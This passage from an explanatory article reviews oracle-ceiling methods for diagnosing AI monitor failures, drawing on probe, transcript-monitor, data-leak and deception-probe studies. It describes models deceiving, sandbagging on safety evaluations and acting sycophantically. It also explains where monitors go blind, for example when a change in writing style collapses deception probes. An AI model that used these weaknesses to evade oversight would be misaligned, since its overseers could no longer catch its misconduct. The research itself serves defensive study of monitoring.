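# Using oracle upper bounds to find where AI monitoring fails

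## What an oracle ceiling is and how it divides a monitor's errors

An AI monitor scores or flags the behaviour of another AI model, called the monitored model, using the text that model reads and writes, its internal computations, or both. Companies run monitors because their models handle far more conversations than people could check. In a few of those conversations, a user wants help with a crime, or the model deceives someone or departs from its instructions.

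Monitors miss some misbehavior for two reasons. The first is signal absence, where the evidence never reached the monitor. For example, a monitor that reads only a model's closing message cannot detect that the model deleted a file ten steps earlier. The second is extraction failure, where the monitor saw the evidence but failed to use it. Signal absence calls for wider access, such as fuller logs, while extraction failure calls for a better monitor. A count of misses alone does not distinguish between the two.

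To tell them apart, researchers build a second monitor with help that no deployed monitor could have, such as the correct labels for the test cases. This second monitor's score is an oracle ceiling, an upper reference point for the real monitor's score. In computer science, an "oracle" is a device that supplies right answers. The comparison is easy to run, but people can easily misread it because the help can change the problem as well as the score.

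### From observation to alarm

A monitor works in stages and can miss a bad case at any of them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a Reflection AI monitor that checks whether users are getting help with cyberattacks from the company's language model, Beam.

The pipeline starts with the monitor's input. Beam processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. Reflection's monitor takes these activations as input, while a text monitor, usually a second language model with instructions on what to look for, takes the words.

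The monitor then turns its input into a score. For activations, it usually does this with a probe, a small classifier trained on them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is called the probe's direction. Suppose the activations at some token were two numbers, 3 and 1, and the direction was 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A token with activations 1 and 4 scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. Training adjusts the weights to raise the scores of bad cases and lower those of harmless ones. Geometrically, the score measures how far the activations lie along the direction, so researchers speak of projecting the activations onto it.

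Real probes handle thousands of numbers per token and must also combine many tokens into one verdict. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in the open model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Probes that scored only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Reflection's probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters instead of a single direction, and its score at each token also reflects earlier messages.

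A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Alfano and colleagues used validation data to set their probe's threshold so that at most 5% of harmless traces (records of single agent sessions) would raise an alarm. On new test traces, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones and caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. A text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe's threshold for the same 5% setting flagged only 0.56%, about a tenth of the false-alarm rate on the test traces. A monitor whose scores rank cases well can still miss harmful ones if its threshold was set on data unlike the data it monitors.

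After an alarm, the system may block the response, steer the model towards a safe reply, or pass the case to a monitor that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds that sends cases scoring between them to a second classifier. This adds another way to miss a case, because the second classifier can overrule a correct alarm.

### Three measures of a monitor

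The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. It matters so much because harmful cases are rare. If 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of them at a false-positive rate of 5% also raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on bad cases and its accuracy on harmless cases. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 bad cases and clears 900 of 1,000 harmless ones, its balanced accuracy is (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 91% of these 1,100 cases, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

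AUROC is the chance that a random bad example scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the bad example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how many bad examples a monitor will catch in use. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

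### Kinds of help

The most common oracle for probes is an ideal direction, learned from correctly labelled examples of the data the probe will be tested on. A deployed probe learns its weights from whatever examples its builders could collect, often synthetic ones. Nobody can deploy the oracle, because real traffic arrives without labels. McKenzie and colleagues tested a weaker version by adding some labelled examples from the target datasets to their synthetic training data, and as few as 32 improved the probes markedly. They treat the improvement as a measure of how much performance a probe loses when it moves from synthetic to real conversations.

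An oracle can also be trained on perfect labels. Most training labels instead come from another language model. GPT-4o labelled the data for the high-stakes probes, for example, and a more elaborate judge labelled Reflection's. Experimenters usually have perfect labels only when they staged the behaviour themselves or when the task has an answer they can check.

Privileged information goes into the monitor's input rather than its training. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares monitors that look for flaws in a model's reasoning. Monitors that judged each step as it appeared, without seeing a conclusion, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.614. This rose to 0.637 when they saw the whole reasoning and the model's own conclusion, and rose further when they saw a conclusion they could trust. A monitor that has to act before the model answers cannot rely on that gain.

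A more limited oracle is the ideal threshold, chosen after looking at the test data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports results with the best threshold on the evaluation data (at a false-positive rate of at most 10%) and with a threshold fixed beforehand on a separate calibration set. The results differ partly because the two thresholds are chosen for different goals. The benchmark gives credit for alarms at the right moment, so choosing the threshold on the evaluation data can result in fewer detections but better timing.

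To say how far a method gets towards an oracle, researchers use the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

Performance gap recovery is 0 for a method that adds nothing to the baseline and 1 for one that matches the oracle. According to *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in research on strong models that learn from weaker ones.

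### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a monitor faces 100 bad cases and may flag at most 5% of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Bad cases caught | Gain | Stage that had lost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 55 | – | – |
| With an ideal threshold | 60 | 5 | Threshold |
| With an ideal readout as well | 90 | 30 | Turning the observation into a score |
| With the missing information as well | 98 | 8 | Observation |
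| Still missed | – | 2 remaining | Unexplained |

As deployed, the monitor misses 45 of the 100 harmful cases. Its threshold was set on older data and is too strict, raising alarms on only 3% of harmless cases when 5% is allowed. An ideal threshold uses the full 5% and catches five more, for a total of 60. The experimenters then keep the 5% limit and replace the probe's direction with the best one for these data, which raises the total to 90. Next, they supply information the monitor could never access, perhaps the output of a tool that wrote to no log, and it catches 98. The last two cases may be mislabeled or depend on information that nobody thought to supply.

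So 35 of the 45 misses are extraction failures, five from the threshold and thirty from the score, and eight are due to signal absence. A team that responded by improving the logs would be working on the smaller problem. It might not even catch those eight, since a monitor that uses its current logs poorly can also use better ones poorly.

Suppose a new training method raises the number the deployed monitor catches from 55 to 72. This recovers 17/35 (49%) of the gap to the oracle that catches 90, but 17/43 (40%) of the gap to the one that catches 98, so the share recovered means little without a description of the oracle.

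The counts in the table are also net, so an ideal readout that gains 30 cases may have caught 34 new ones and missed 4 that the old probe caught. The split depends on the order in which the experimenters add the oracles.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides real failures in a similar way. One test deleted 484 requirements from the task documents of software projects, and the monitor had to identify where the code had settled a point that the documents now left open. Kimi K3 failed on 258 of them. In 31 cases it never selected the file with the evidence, and in another 31 it selected the file but the relevant lines did not appear in the view it received. In the remaining 196 it received the evidence but misjudged it. Across three monitors, such misjudgements made up 74% to 81% of failures on this test. On a second test, in which the code departed from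 its documentation, they made up 69% to 77% of the failures to locate the change.

This audit uses records of what each monitor received, but no oracle. It shows that the evidence was in the monitor's input, but not that any reader could have reached the right verdict from that input. Sun and colleagues allow that poor presentation may account for some of the misjudgements. An oracle that reached the right verdict from the same input would show that it was possible.

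### High scores and low scores

A high oracle score is more informative than a low one. It shows that the oracle's input contains information that separates bad cases from good ones, and that at least one procedure can extract it. If the deployed monitor has the same input and scores low, it is failing to extract that information. A low oracle score shows only that this particular oracle failed, since another might have succeeded.

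For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and a case is bad when exactly one of them is 1. A two-step rule can classify every case correctly from these activations, but if the four combinations are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A researcher who used the best linear probe as the oracle would wrongly report that the activations contain nothing useful.

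High scores can also mislead. With several thousand activations and only a few hundred examples, some direction will generally separate the examples under any labelling, even a random one. An ideal direction must therefore be tested on held-out examples from the target dataset. Even then, it may detect a cue that leaks the label instead of the behaviour of interest, which can inflate the ceiling.

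A probe's high score on activations shows that the information is accessible there, not that it is unavailable elsewhere. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that activations are a fixed function of the model's input, so an observer with unlimited skill and everything that went into computing them would learn nothing more from them. The activations may still be very useful to an observer with limited skill.

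A low ceiling becomes strong evidence when someone proves that nothing could exceed it. Huang (2026) shows in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that if two cases produce the same observation but have opposite true labels, no checker that uses only that observation can be right on both. Consider a customer-service agent with a rule against restoring a phone line after the contract has ended. In two runs the records show an active contract, but in one of them the contract has lapsed and the record is out of date. Every monitor that reads only the log must return the same verdict on both runs and get one wrong, so we can prove signal absence without testing any monitor.

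When observations overlap without being identical, the upper bound is the Bayes-optimal monitor, which uses the true probability of each label given its observations and always picks the likelier one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) relies on the fact that no monitor with the same input can be more accurate. Outside artificial settings, the true probabilities are rarely known, so most published ceilings measure the performance of one good attempt at monitoring.

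Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning outside AI monitoring in *BehaviorBench*, a benchmark in which language models predict the bets of 2,000 prediction-market accounts from the accounts' earlier behaviour. The best model chose the right final side in 73% of cases, compared with 53% for a baseline without any history. To explain the remaining errors, Yang and colleagues separate interface failure from observability failure. Interface failure, a form of extraction failure, occurs when the evidence exists but the input does not present it in a usable form. Observability failure, which is signal absence, occurs when the decision depended on things outside the record, such as a trader's hidden constraints. In their reading, a large gain from an oracle indicates structure that current inputs don't expose, whereas a limited gain may reflect missing information, ambiguous labels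 or hard cases.

### What the oracle may know and what it may do

The linear probe in the toy case had all the information it needed. What held it back was the set of things it could do with that information. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, turns this into a definition. Let I be the information available to an oracle and A the set of actions open to it. The ceiling is

J*(I, A) = the highest value of J(π) over all policies π that use only I and act only within A,

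where J is the score and a policy is any rule for choosing actions. Adding information or actions can never lower this ceiling. The proof takes one line: every policy that was available before is still available, because a policy may ignore the additions, and the best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of a smaller one. The result concerns the best possible policy. A trained monitor may well get worse when its builders hand it more text, because it has to learn what to ignore.

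Alzahrani's test case is an automated investor in a simulated market, with no language model in it. The market switches between three hidden states (bull, stagnation and crisis), and since the simulator records the true state, it is possible to compute what perfect knowledge of it would be worth. The score is the Sharpe ratio, average return divided by volatility. The actual agent reached 0.56. Four reference policies, under the same trading limits and costs, had successively wider action sets:

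| Action set | What the policy may do | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Hold the best fixed blend of two standard portfolios, ignoring the market state | 0.78 |
| L1 | Switch between those two portfolios, knowing the state | 0.84 |
| L2 | Use a separate set of weights for each state | 1.06 |
| L3 | Follow the best sequence of weights in hindsight | 1.28 |

In paired runs on the same simulated histories, L1 beat L0 by 0.07 ± 0.08, a range that includes zero. L2, which has exactly the same knowledge of the market's state as L1, beat L0 by 0.28 ± 0.08. L1's gain was small because its choice of actions was narrow, so it understates the value of knowing the market's state.

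For a monitor, the information might be the transcript, the activations, or the transcript together with the true answer. The actions include what kind of function it may compute (a single direction or something more flexible) and when and how it may intervene. Huang gives an example of limits on intervention. A gate that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls can enforce a ban on restoring a line whose recorded contract has ended, but it cannot enforce a rule that the agent must run a diagnostic after every repair, because refusing calls cannot make the agent run one. An auditor who reads the finished log can easily detect a missing diagnostic. The auditor's score is therefore the wrong ceiling for the gate, even if both see the same log up to the moment of decision.

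A downstream component can also hide the value of better information. When Alzahrani fed the true market state to the component that generates scenarios for the investor, the Sharpe ratio barely moved (+0.041 ± 0.153). The component discarded most of that information, reproducing only 29% of the true difference in average returns between bull and crisis markets. Alzahrani therefore calls the question of whether better detection of the state would help "unresolved". Similarly, if a monitor gets the missing evidence and does no better, its readout may be discarding that evidence.

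In a separate set of runs, bypassing the scenario generator raised the ratio from 0.465 to 1.141. The reference policy, L2, scored 1.023 in those runs, so the bypass recovered 0.676 / 0.558, or 121%, of the gap. The share can exceed 100% because L2 was a good policy but not the best one available, and here the excess shows that L2 was not the true ceiling. If the bypass had reached only 0.9, the formula would have given 78%, and readers could not have told from that figure that the true ceiling was higher than L2.

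## Transcript monitors measured against a provable best score

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) built a monitoring test whose best possible score follows from a short proof. The monitors are language models that read a single transcript and decide whether the reply contains another customer's data. The best possible score accounts for information missing from the transcript, so a monitor that scores below it is failing to use evidence in the transcript or lacks some knowledge needed to interpret it.

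### Why one transcript can hide a leak

Companies that host language models usually serve many customers from the same machines, and sometimes one customer's data ends up in another's reply. This happened on the internet company Cloudflare's service for the language model GLM-5.3 between 27 August and 9 September 2026. In *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), Cloudflare traced the leak to a mismatched setting that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model. According to *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, SGLang rejected prompts that were too long for its memory, but the machines that wrote the replies carried on and read memory pages that still held other customers' text. Customers received 155 of these replies, which were fluent and came with no error message. Cloudflare's tests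 had checked status codes and speed but never the content of the replies, and an outside security researcher reported the problem.

A monitor that read the replies might have caught some leaks of this kind, but others can't be detected from the text. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant which delivery address it has on file, and the assistant answers "14 Mill Lane". That is fine if the customer lives there, but if the address is another customer's, the assistant has leaked private data. The transcript is the same in both cases, as the log was in Huang's example of the lapsed phone contract.

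The rule is noninterference, which means the reply to one customer must not depend on another customer's private data. Checking it requires running the same request twice, with different data in the other customer's account, and seeing whether the reply changes. Computer scientists call such a rule a 2-safety hyperproperty, because a violation shows up only in a pair of runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves, for a related property of AI agents, that no monitor of single runs can catch every violation without false alarms. Such a monitor could block every disclosure once an agent has read something it was not authorised to read, but it would also block harmless runs.

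These impossibility results concern the worst case, but in practice some leaks are obvious. If the assistant answers that the delivery address is "O+", it has evidently read out someone's blood type. Xu's bound covers obvious leaks like this one, leaks that are impossible to detect, and everything in between.

### Deriving the bound

The bound uses the total variation distance (TV) between the transcripts of clean runs and those of leaking runs. TV is the largest difference, over all groups of possible transcripts, between how often clean runs fall into a group and how often leaking runs do. It is 0 if clean and leaking runs produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one.

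As an invented example, suppose a reply can only name a customer's loyalty tier. Clean runs name bronze 50% of the time, silver 30% and gold 20%. Leaking runs name bronze 20% of the time, silver 30% and gold 50%. The probability of the group containing only bronze differs by 30 percentage points between clean and leaking runs, and no other group of tiers differs by more, so the distance is 0.3.

Now take any monitor, and let A be the set of transcripts it approves. Write P₀(A) for the share of clean runs that fall in A and P₁(A) for the share of leaking runs that do. The monitor is right about P₀(A) of the clean runs and about 1 − P₁(A) of the leaks. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

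balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The difference in the last bracket compares how often clean and leaking runs fall into one group of transcripts. By definition it cannot exceed the total variation distance, so

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

A monitor reaches this bound if it approves every transcript that is more common among clean runs and blocks every one that is more common among leaks. In the loyalty example, it approves bronze and blocks gold, and its decision on silver doesn't affect its score. If it approves silver, it approves 80% of the clean runs and blocks 50% of the leaks, for a balanced accuracy of 65%, which is ½ + ½ × 0.3. A monitor that decides partly by chance cannot do better, because its expected score is an average of the scores of monitors that don't use chance.

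The derivation does not depend on how capable the monitor is, so a future model with unlimited time would face the same bound if it saw the same transcript. Xu presents the inequality as a classical result of statistics and the measurements as new. The ideal monitor here is Bayes-optimal, like the one that *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* applies to reasoning text.

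### Fixing the distance with interchangeable values

In real traffic nobody knows the total variation distance, so Xu's benchmark generates cases with a distance set in advance. It has 40 personal fields, such as a delivery address, and a list of four values for each. The four values share a type and format, so none looks more suspicious than another. To make a case, a program draws two different values from the list at random and flips a fair coin to decide which belongs to the customer and which to somebody else. A clean reply states the customer's value, and a leaking reply states the other one. Because ownership is random, every value is exactly as likely to appear in a clean reply as in a leaking one, so the distance is 0 and the bound is 50%.

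Xu then makes some leaks visible. With probability λ, the leaked value comes from a different field's list, such as a blood type in the address field. No value is on two lists, so the total variation distance equals λ and the bound is ½ + ½λ.

If λ = 0.4, about 40 of every 100 leaking replies show a value from the wrong list, and about 60 look just like clean replies. The best monitor blocks only the 40, so it catches 40% of the leaks and clears all the clean replies. Its balanced accuracy is (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%, which equals ½ + ½ × 0.4. A monitor that also blocked half of the normal-looking replies would catch 70% of the leaks but clear only half of the clean replies, so its balanced accuracy would fall to 60%.

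Xu also wrote a 20-line program that blocks any value missing from the requested field's list. It reaches the best achievable score at every setting of λ.

### How the language models scored

Xu tested nine language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At λ = 0, where no monitor can beat chance, they averaged about 50.6%, which is within sampling noise of 50%. At λ = 1, where every leak shows a value from the wrong field and the short program scores 100%, the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

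Size and general ability did not seem to help. Some of the strongest models were among the worst, because they gave nearly the same verdict whatever the reply contained. Xu found no significant link between a model's capability and its shortfall, but a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. The bound still applies to newer models, but the 60.9% figure may not.

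One could object that the program has an unfair advantage, since it holds all the lists and the language models hold none. Xu answers this by dividing a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. Consider all the monitors that someone could build with a given stock of background knowledge, and let TV_H be the largest difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) that any of them can achieve. The three parts are:

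- irreducible: ½ − ½ TV
- knowledge: ½ (TV − TV_H)
- utilisation: ½ + ½ TV_H − balanced accuracy

The three components add up to 1 − balanced accuracy because the intermediate terms cancel. Signal absence is irreducible. Knowledge and utilisation deficits are both extraction failures, but they need different fixes: a monitor with a knowledge deficit lacks some fact it needs, whereas one with a utilisation deficit has the information it needs but isn't applying it.

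A negative control shows why the distinction matters. Xu again set the distance to 1 but took the leaked value from the requested field's own list. The program that generated the cases had designated one of the four values, and leaking replies showed that one. Anyone who knew which value it was could score 100%, but general knowledge about addresses would not help. The language models averaged 49.8%, and the list-checking program did no better.

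| Setting | Bound | Model average | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked value interchangeable with the customer's | 50% | 50.6% | 50 | 0 | about 0 |
| Leaked value from another field | 100% | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Leaked value designated within the field's own list | 100% | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |

*The last three columns are in percentage points.*

The bound of 100% in the bottom row is correct, but a team that saw only the bound and the score would think its monitor was failing to use a perfect signal. Rewriting the prompt would not raise the score unless the new prompt happened to specify which value to look for.

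The zero for knowledge in the middle row, which Xu didn't measure, comes from the argument that anyone who knows roughly what an address looks like can tell that a value from another field is wrong. That holds when the value is a blood type. But if two of the 40 fields had similar formats, such as two kinds of date, the program would catch a swap between them and a reader without the lists might not. Some of the 39.1 points would then belong under knowledge.

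### One added instruction

If the models already have the knowledge they need, a reminder of what to check should help. Xu added a rule to the prompt telling them to check whether the stated value is the right kind for the requested field, and to block the reply if it isn't. Across the seven models tested with and without the rule, the average at λ = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. That closes 61% of the gap to 100%, calculated as (83.8 − 58.9) / (100 − 58.9).

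At λ = 0 the same rule left the average at chance (50.3% before, 49.2% after). This is a check on the data as well as the models, because no instruction can help when the distance is zero. A rise would have meant that the supposedly interchangeable values contained a cue.

Xu concludes that the shortfall comes mostly from a missing procedure and little from a lack of ability. The 24.9-point gain supports this, but the original prompt left a lot unsaid. It described the model as the privacy monitor of a service with many customers and asked whether the session was "safe to release". A model could notice that "O+" makes no sense as a delivery address, put it down to an ordinary mistake, and see no privacy problem. The added rule also attributed values of the wrong kind to another customer's data. This is true in the benchmark, where only leaks produce such values, but in a real service they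 might be a model's error. The rule therefore supplied a fact about the test as well as a procedure, and some of the gain could come from that fact.

People make the same misjudgement. On 6 July 2026, weeks before the leak at Cloudflare began, another SGLang user reported the bug that caused it. According to KIberblick, the report described nonsensical output and did not mention a data leak.

Xu also capped the models' output at 40 tokens when asking for a plain verdict and requested only the decision, so the 60.9% measures verdicts given without written reasoning. A monitor that wrote out its reasoning first might notice the mismatch without a reminder. Xu acknowledges that, since one instruction closed 61% of the gap, nobody knows how far other wordings could move the scores. The remaining 16.2 points are still unexplained and could come from either weak models or an incomplete instruction.

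### Information and procedure

At λ = 0, a monitor can't distinguish leaks from clean replies using the transcript alone, so it needs extra information. Xu tried two sources. One was a replay, where the service runs the same request again with different data in the other customer's account. If the stated value changes, the reply depended on that data. The other was a full oracle, which gave the monitor the customer's true stored value. Each monitor ran either with or without an explicit rule to compare the two values and block the reply if they differed. When a monitor had the rule but only one transcript, it had nothing to compare, so Xu told it to imagine the second run and apply the rule to the imagined result.

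| Information | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagined second run) |
| A replayed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The true stored value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

*Average balanced accuracy. The bottom row covers six of the models.*

Imagining the second run gave the model no evidence. When Xu recorded the imagined values, they matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, although a random pick from the four values would match 25% of the time. In 62% of cases the model repeated the value it had already seen. It then found no difference and nearly always approved the reply, as the rule required. When it invented a different value, the rule required it to block the reply, but it did so only 15% of the time, which was reasonable enough because it had made up the discrepancy.

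Nobody can tell from these single transcripts whether a reply is a leak. Xu gave the models the option to say so, and they took it 12.6% of the time. Otherwise, their answers reflected their own biases. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. A monitor with a balanced accuracy near 50% may therefore let almost everything through, or it may block so much that it would shut down most of the service.

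The middle row of the table makes it hard to say which resource matters more, because the gain from each depends on which is added first. Together, the second run and the rule raise the monitor's accuracy from 50.5% to 90.0%. A team that adds the second run first gains 15.3 points, reaching 65.8%, and then another 24.2 from the rule, so it will consider the rule more valuable. A team that starts with the rule loses 0.1 points and then gains 39.6 from the second run, so it will attribute all of the improvement to the run.

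Neither team has made a mistake. The rule is useless without a second value to compare, and models given only the second value use it poorly. Averaging the two orders, as game theorists do with the Shapley value (a way to divide a joint gain among its contributors), would credit the second run with about 27 points and the rule with about 12, but no team that added them one at a time would see those gains. Reporting all four cells is more informative because it shows that 24.3 of the 39.5 points appear only when the monitor has both, which can't be learned by adding oracles one at a time in a single order.

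The bottom row shows how an oracle ceiling can be measured too low. The true stored value settles every case, yet monitors that had it averaged only 68.2% without the rule, and one scored 49%. With the rule, all six models scored 100%, so they were able to compare two strings. A researcher who tested them only without the rule might have concluded that even perfect information was of limited use.

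Measured from the 50.5% baseline, the monitor with a replay and a rule recovered about 80% of the gap to the oracle with the rule, and about 223% of the gap to the oracle without it. (The figures are approximate, because the oracle scores come from fewer models.)

### The cost of a second run

A deployed monitor would not have the true stored value. If it did, the service could check the reply against it. A replay is more realistic, but the operator must be able to rerun requests with altered data, and a system that recognised the replay as a test could behave differently. In Xu's experiment, using replays instead of the stored value lowered the score by ten points, and scores for individual models ranged from 70% to 100%.

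Real models also reword their answers from one run to the next, so a monitor that blocks any difference would block nearly everything. Xu had the monitors compare only the stated value across several runs. A leak then stays hidden only if the other customer's value is the same every time. With four possible values and two runs, the chance of that is 1 in 4, so an ideal monitor catches 75% of leaks and clears every clean reply, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. With four runs, the chance falls to 1 in 64 and the ideal balanced accuracy rises to 99.2%. The language models scored close to these ideals, at 88.4% and 99.3%.

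That success depends on knowing which detail to check. In another test, the replies also mentioned a second personal detail in passing, and sometimes the leak was in that detail. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of the leaks in that value but 1.4% of those in the passing detail. When Xu told them to block on any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in the passing detail but also blocked 75.7% of the clean replies.

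Xu derives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose a monitor compares a set S of the details in a reply. Let P be the chance that a leak falls in S, and β the chance that nothing in S changes innocently between the two runs. Comparing more details raises P but lowers β. The monitor raises a false alarm on 1 − β of the clean replies, and its balanced accuracy is ½ (1 + Pβ).

In an invented example, a reply has 20 details, each equally likely to carry the leak and each with a 20% chance of changing innocently. A monitor that compares all 20 has P = 1, but β is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so its balanced accuracy is barely above 50%. One that compares a single detail has P = 0.05 and β = 0.8, which gives 52%. Comparing four or five details is best, but reaches only 54%. One way to raise the accuracy is to compare the meaning of an answer instead of its wording, which reduces the innocent changes. The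 formula assumes that the details vary independently, which they rarely do in ordinary prose.

Leaks that only shift the odds of a reply take even more runs to detect. If another customer's data makes some answer slightly more likely, two runs can't prove it. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes about four times as many runs.

### Sycophancy and longer sessions

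To see whether the results apply beyond data leaks, Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe. In each transcript, the user expressed a view about one of 40 factual claims and the model agreed. An honest model would agree because the user was right, and a sycophantic one would agree whatever the user thought. Xu kept only transcripts that looked the same in both cases, so the total variation distance was again zero. The second run reversed the user's view, so that an honest model would contradict the user and a sycophantic one would change its answer to agree.

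Seven monitors averaged 49.6% with one transcript and 50.2% with an imagined second run, so they failed here just as they had on data leaks. A real second run and a rule for comparing the runs helped less than they had on data leaks. The second run raised the average to 80.6%, and the rule added only 3.3 points, for an average of 83.9%, compared with 24.2 points for data leaks. With both, scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored 50%, though it had scored in the high nineties on data leaks with the same help. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%).

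So a team that validated its monitor on data leaks and then used it for sycophancy might have had no working monitor. Xu suggests that sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and a model's awareness of being evaluated both have the same two-run structure, but the experiments don't cover either.

Session length made no difference to monitors that had one transcript. In simulated agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, their scores stayed near chance and within 0.7 points of each other. When the monitors also had a second run and the rule, five of the seven models held steady or improved as the sessions grew, while Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points. Those two models' results on short sessions showed no sign of this drop.

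All of these transcripts are synthetic. Xu also exploited a known bug in a production inference server to make the serving code deliver another customer's stored value, and the monitors showed the same pattern, but the values still came from the benchmark's lists. Real customers' data would be messier. Some leaks would stand out because they clashed with the rest of a conversation, and others would be buried in long documents. No one has measured the total variation distance of real leaks, so it is unclear where on the scale from λ = 0 to λ = 1 a deployed monitor operates. Xu also did not test whether an attacker who controls the other customer's data could plant differences that distract the monitor from the one that matters.

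### The size cue in the first version

In the first version of the benchmark, Xu wrote one pair of values by hand for each of the 40 fields. Two frontier language models then judged whether the pairs were plausible and whether a single transcript could reveal the leak. Both models approved all 40 pairs.

The 50% bound that Xu had assumed for single transcripts was false. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier than the other, and in 25 of those it was the leaked value. If the leaked value had been picked at random from each pair, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 36,000 tries. The bias is visible only across the whole set, but a monitor could use it to beat chance on these data by distrusting large values, without considering what the field was.

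The size cue also inflated the oracle scores. Monitors given the true stored value but no comparison rule averaged 90% in the first version, but 68.2% after Xu replaced the handwritten pairs with random draws and coin flips. The models had been relying partly on size and using the stored value less than it seemed. In the corrected data, adding a comparison rule raises the average by 31.8 points. The old figure left room for a gain of at most ten points and would have led readers to conclude that models use an oracle well without being told how.

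Correcting the data also overturned two other findings. One model had scored exactly 50% under every protocol, and Xu had described it as beyond rescue, but it reached 79% on the corrected data. Reasoning had also appeared to make monitors worse, and that effect reversed. The check that exposed the problem takes two lines of code, which count how often the leaked value is the larger one and compare that count with the 50% expected by chance.

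## Deception probes and the best available direction

Xu could calculate the best possible score because a program with known odds had generated every transcript. Nobody knows those odds for a model's activations, so researchers who want a ceiling for a probe train another probe with labels that the first one lacked. A ceiling is useful for deception probes because they often score close to 1 on held-out examples from their own dataset (the source) but much lower on another dataset (the target), sometimes below 0.5. Either the target activations lack evidence of deception, or the probe's direction misses it.

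### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) supplied the datasets for much of this research. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as it either followed contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive or responded to simple roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, but the researchers still considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

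Probes did much worse on smaller models. The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* describes probes for five of them, trained on the roleplaying data and tested on the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) data. The AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. An oracle that supplied only the correct sign for the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.727 and 0.843, but choosing the sign without an oracle requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

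A change in writing style can defeat a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) covers four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. Adding restyled examples to the training data brought their average AUROC back to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from that data. Since the retraining used no labels from the test styles, the activations must have already contained a usable signal, which the original training data was too narrow to isolate.

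A new kind of deception is a bigger change for a probe than a new style. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual truth, but training on all domains together produced a direction that worked across them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by contrast, using specialised probes for specific types of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration or lying under pressure, improved detection accuracy by 20% on average across ten scenarios.

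### A transfer test with three targets

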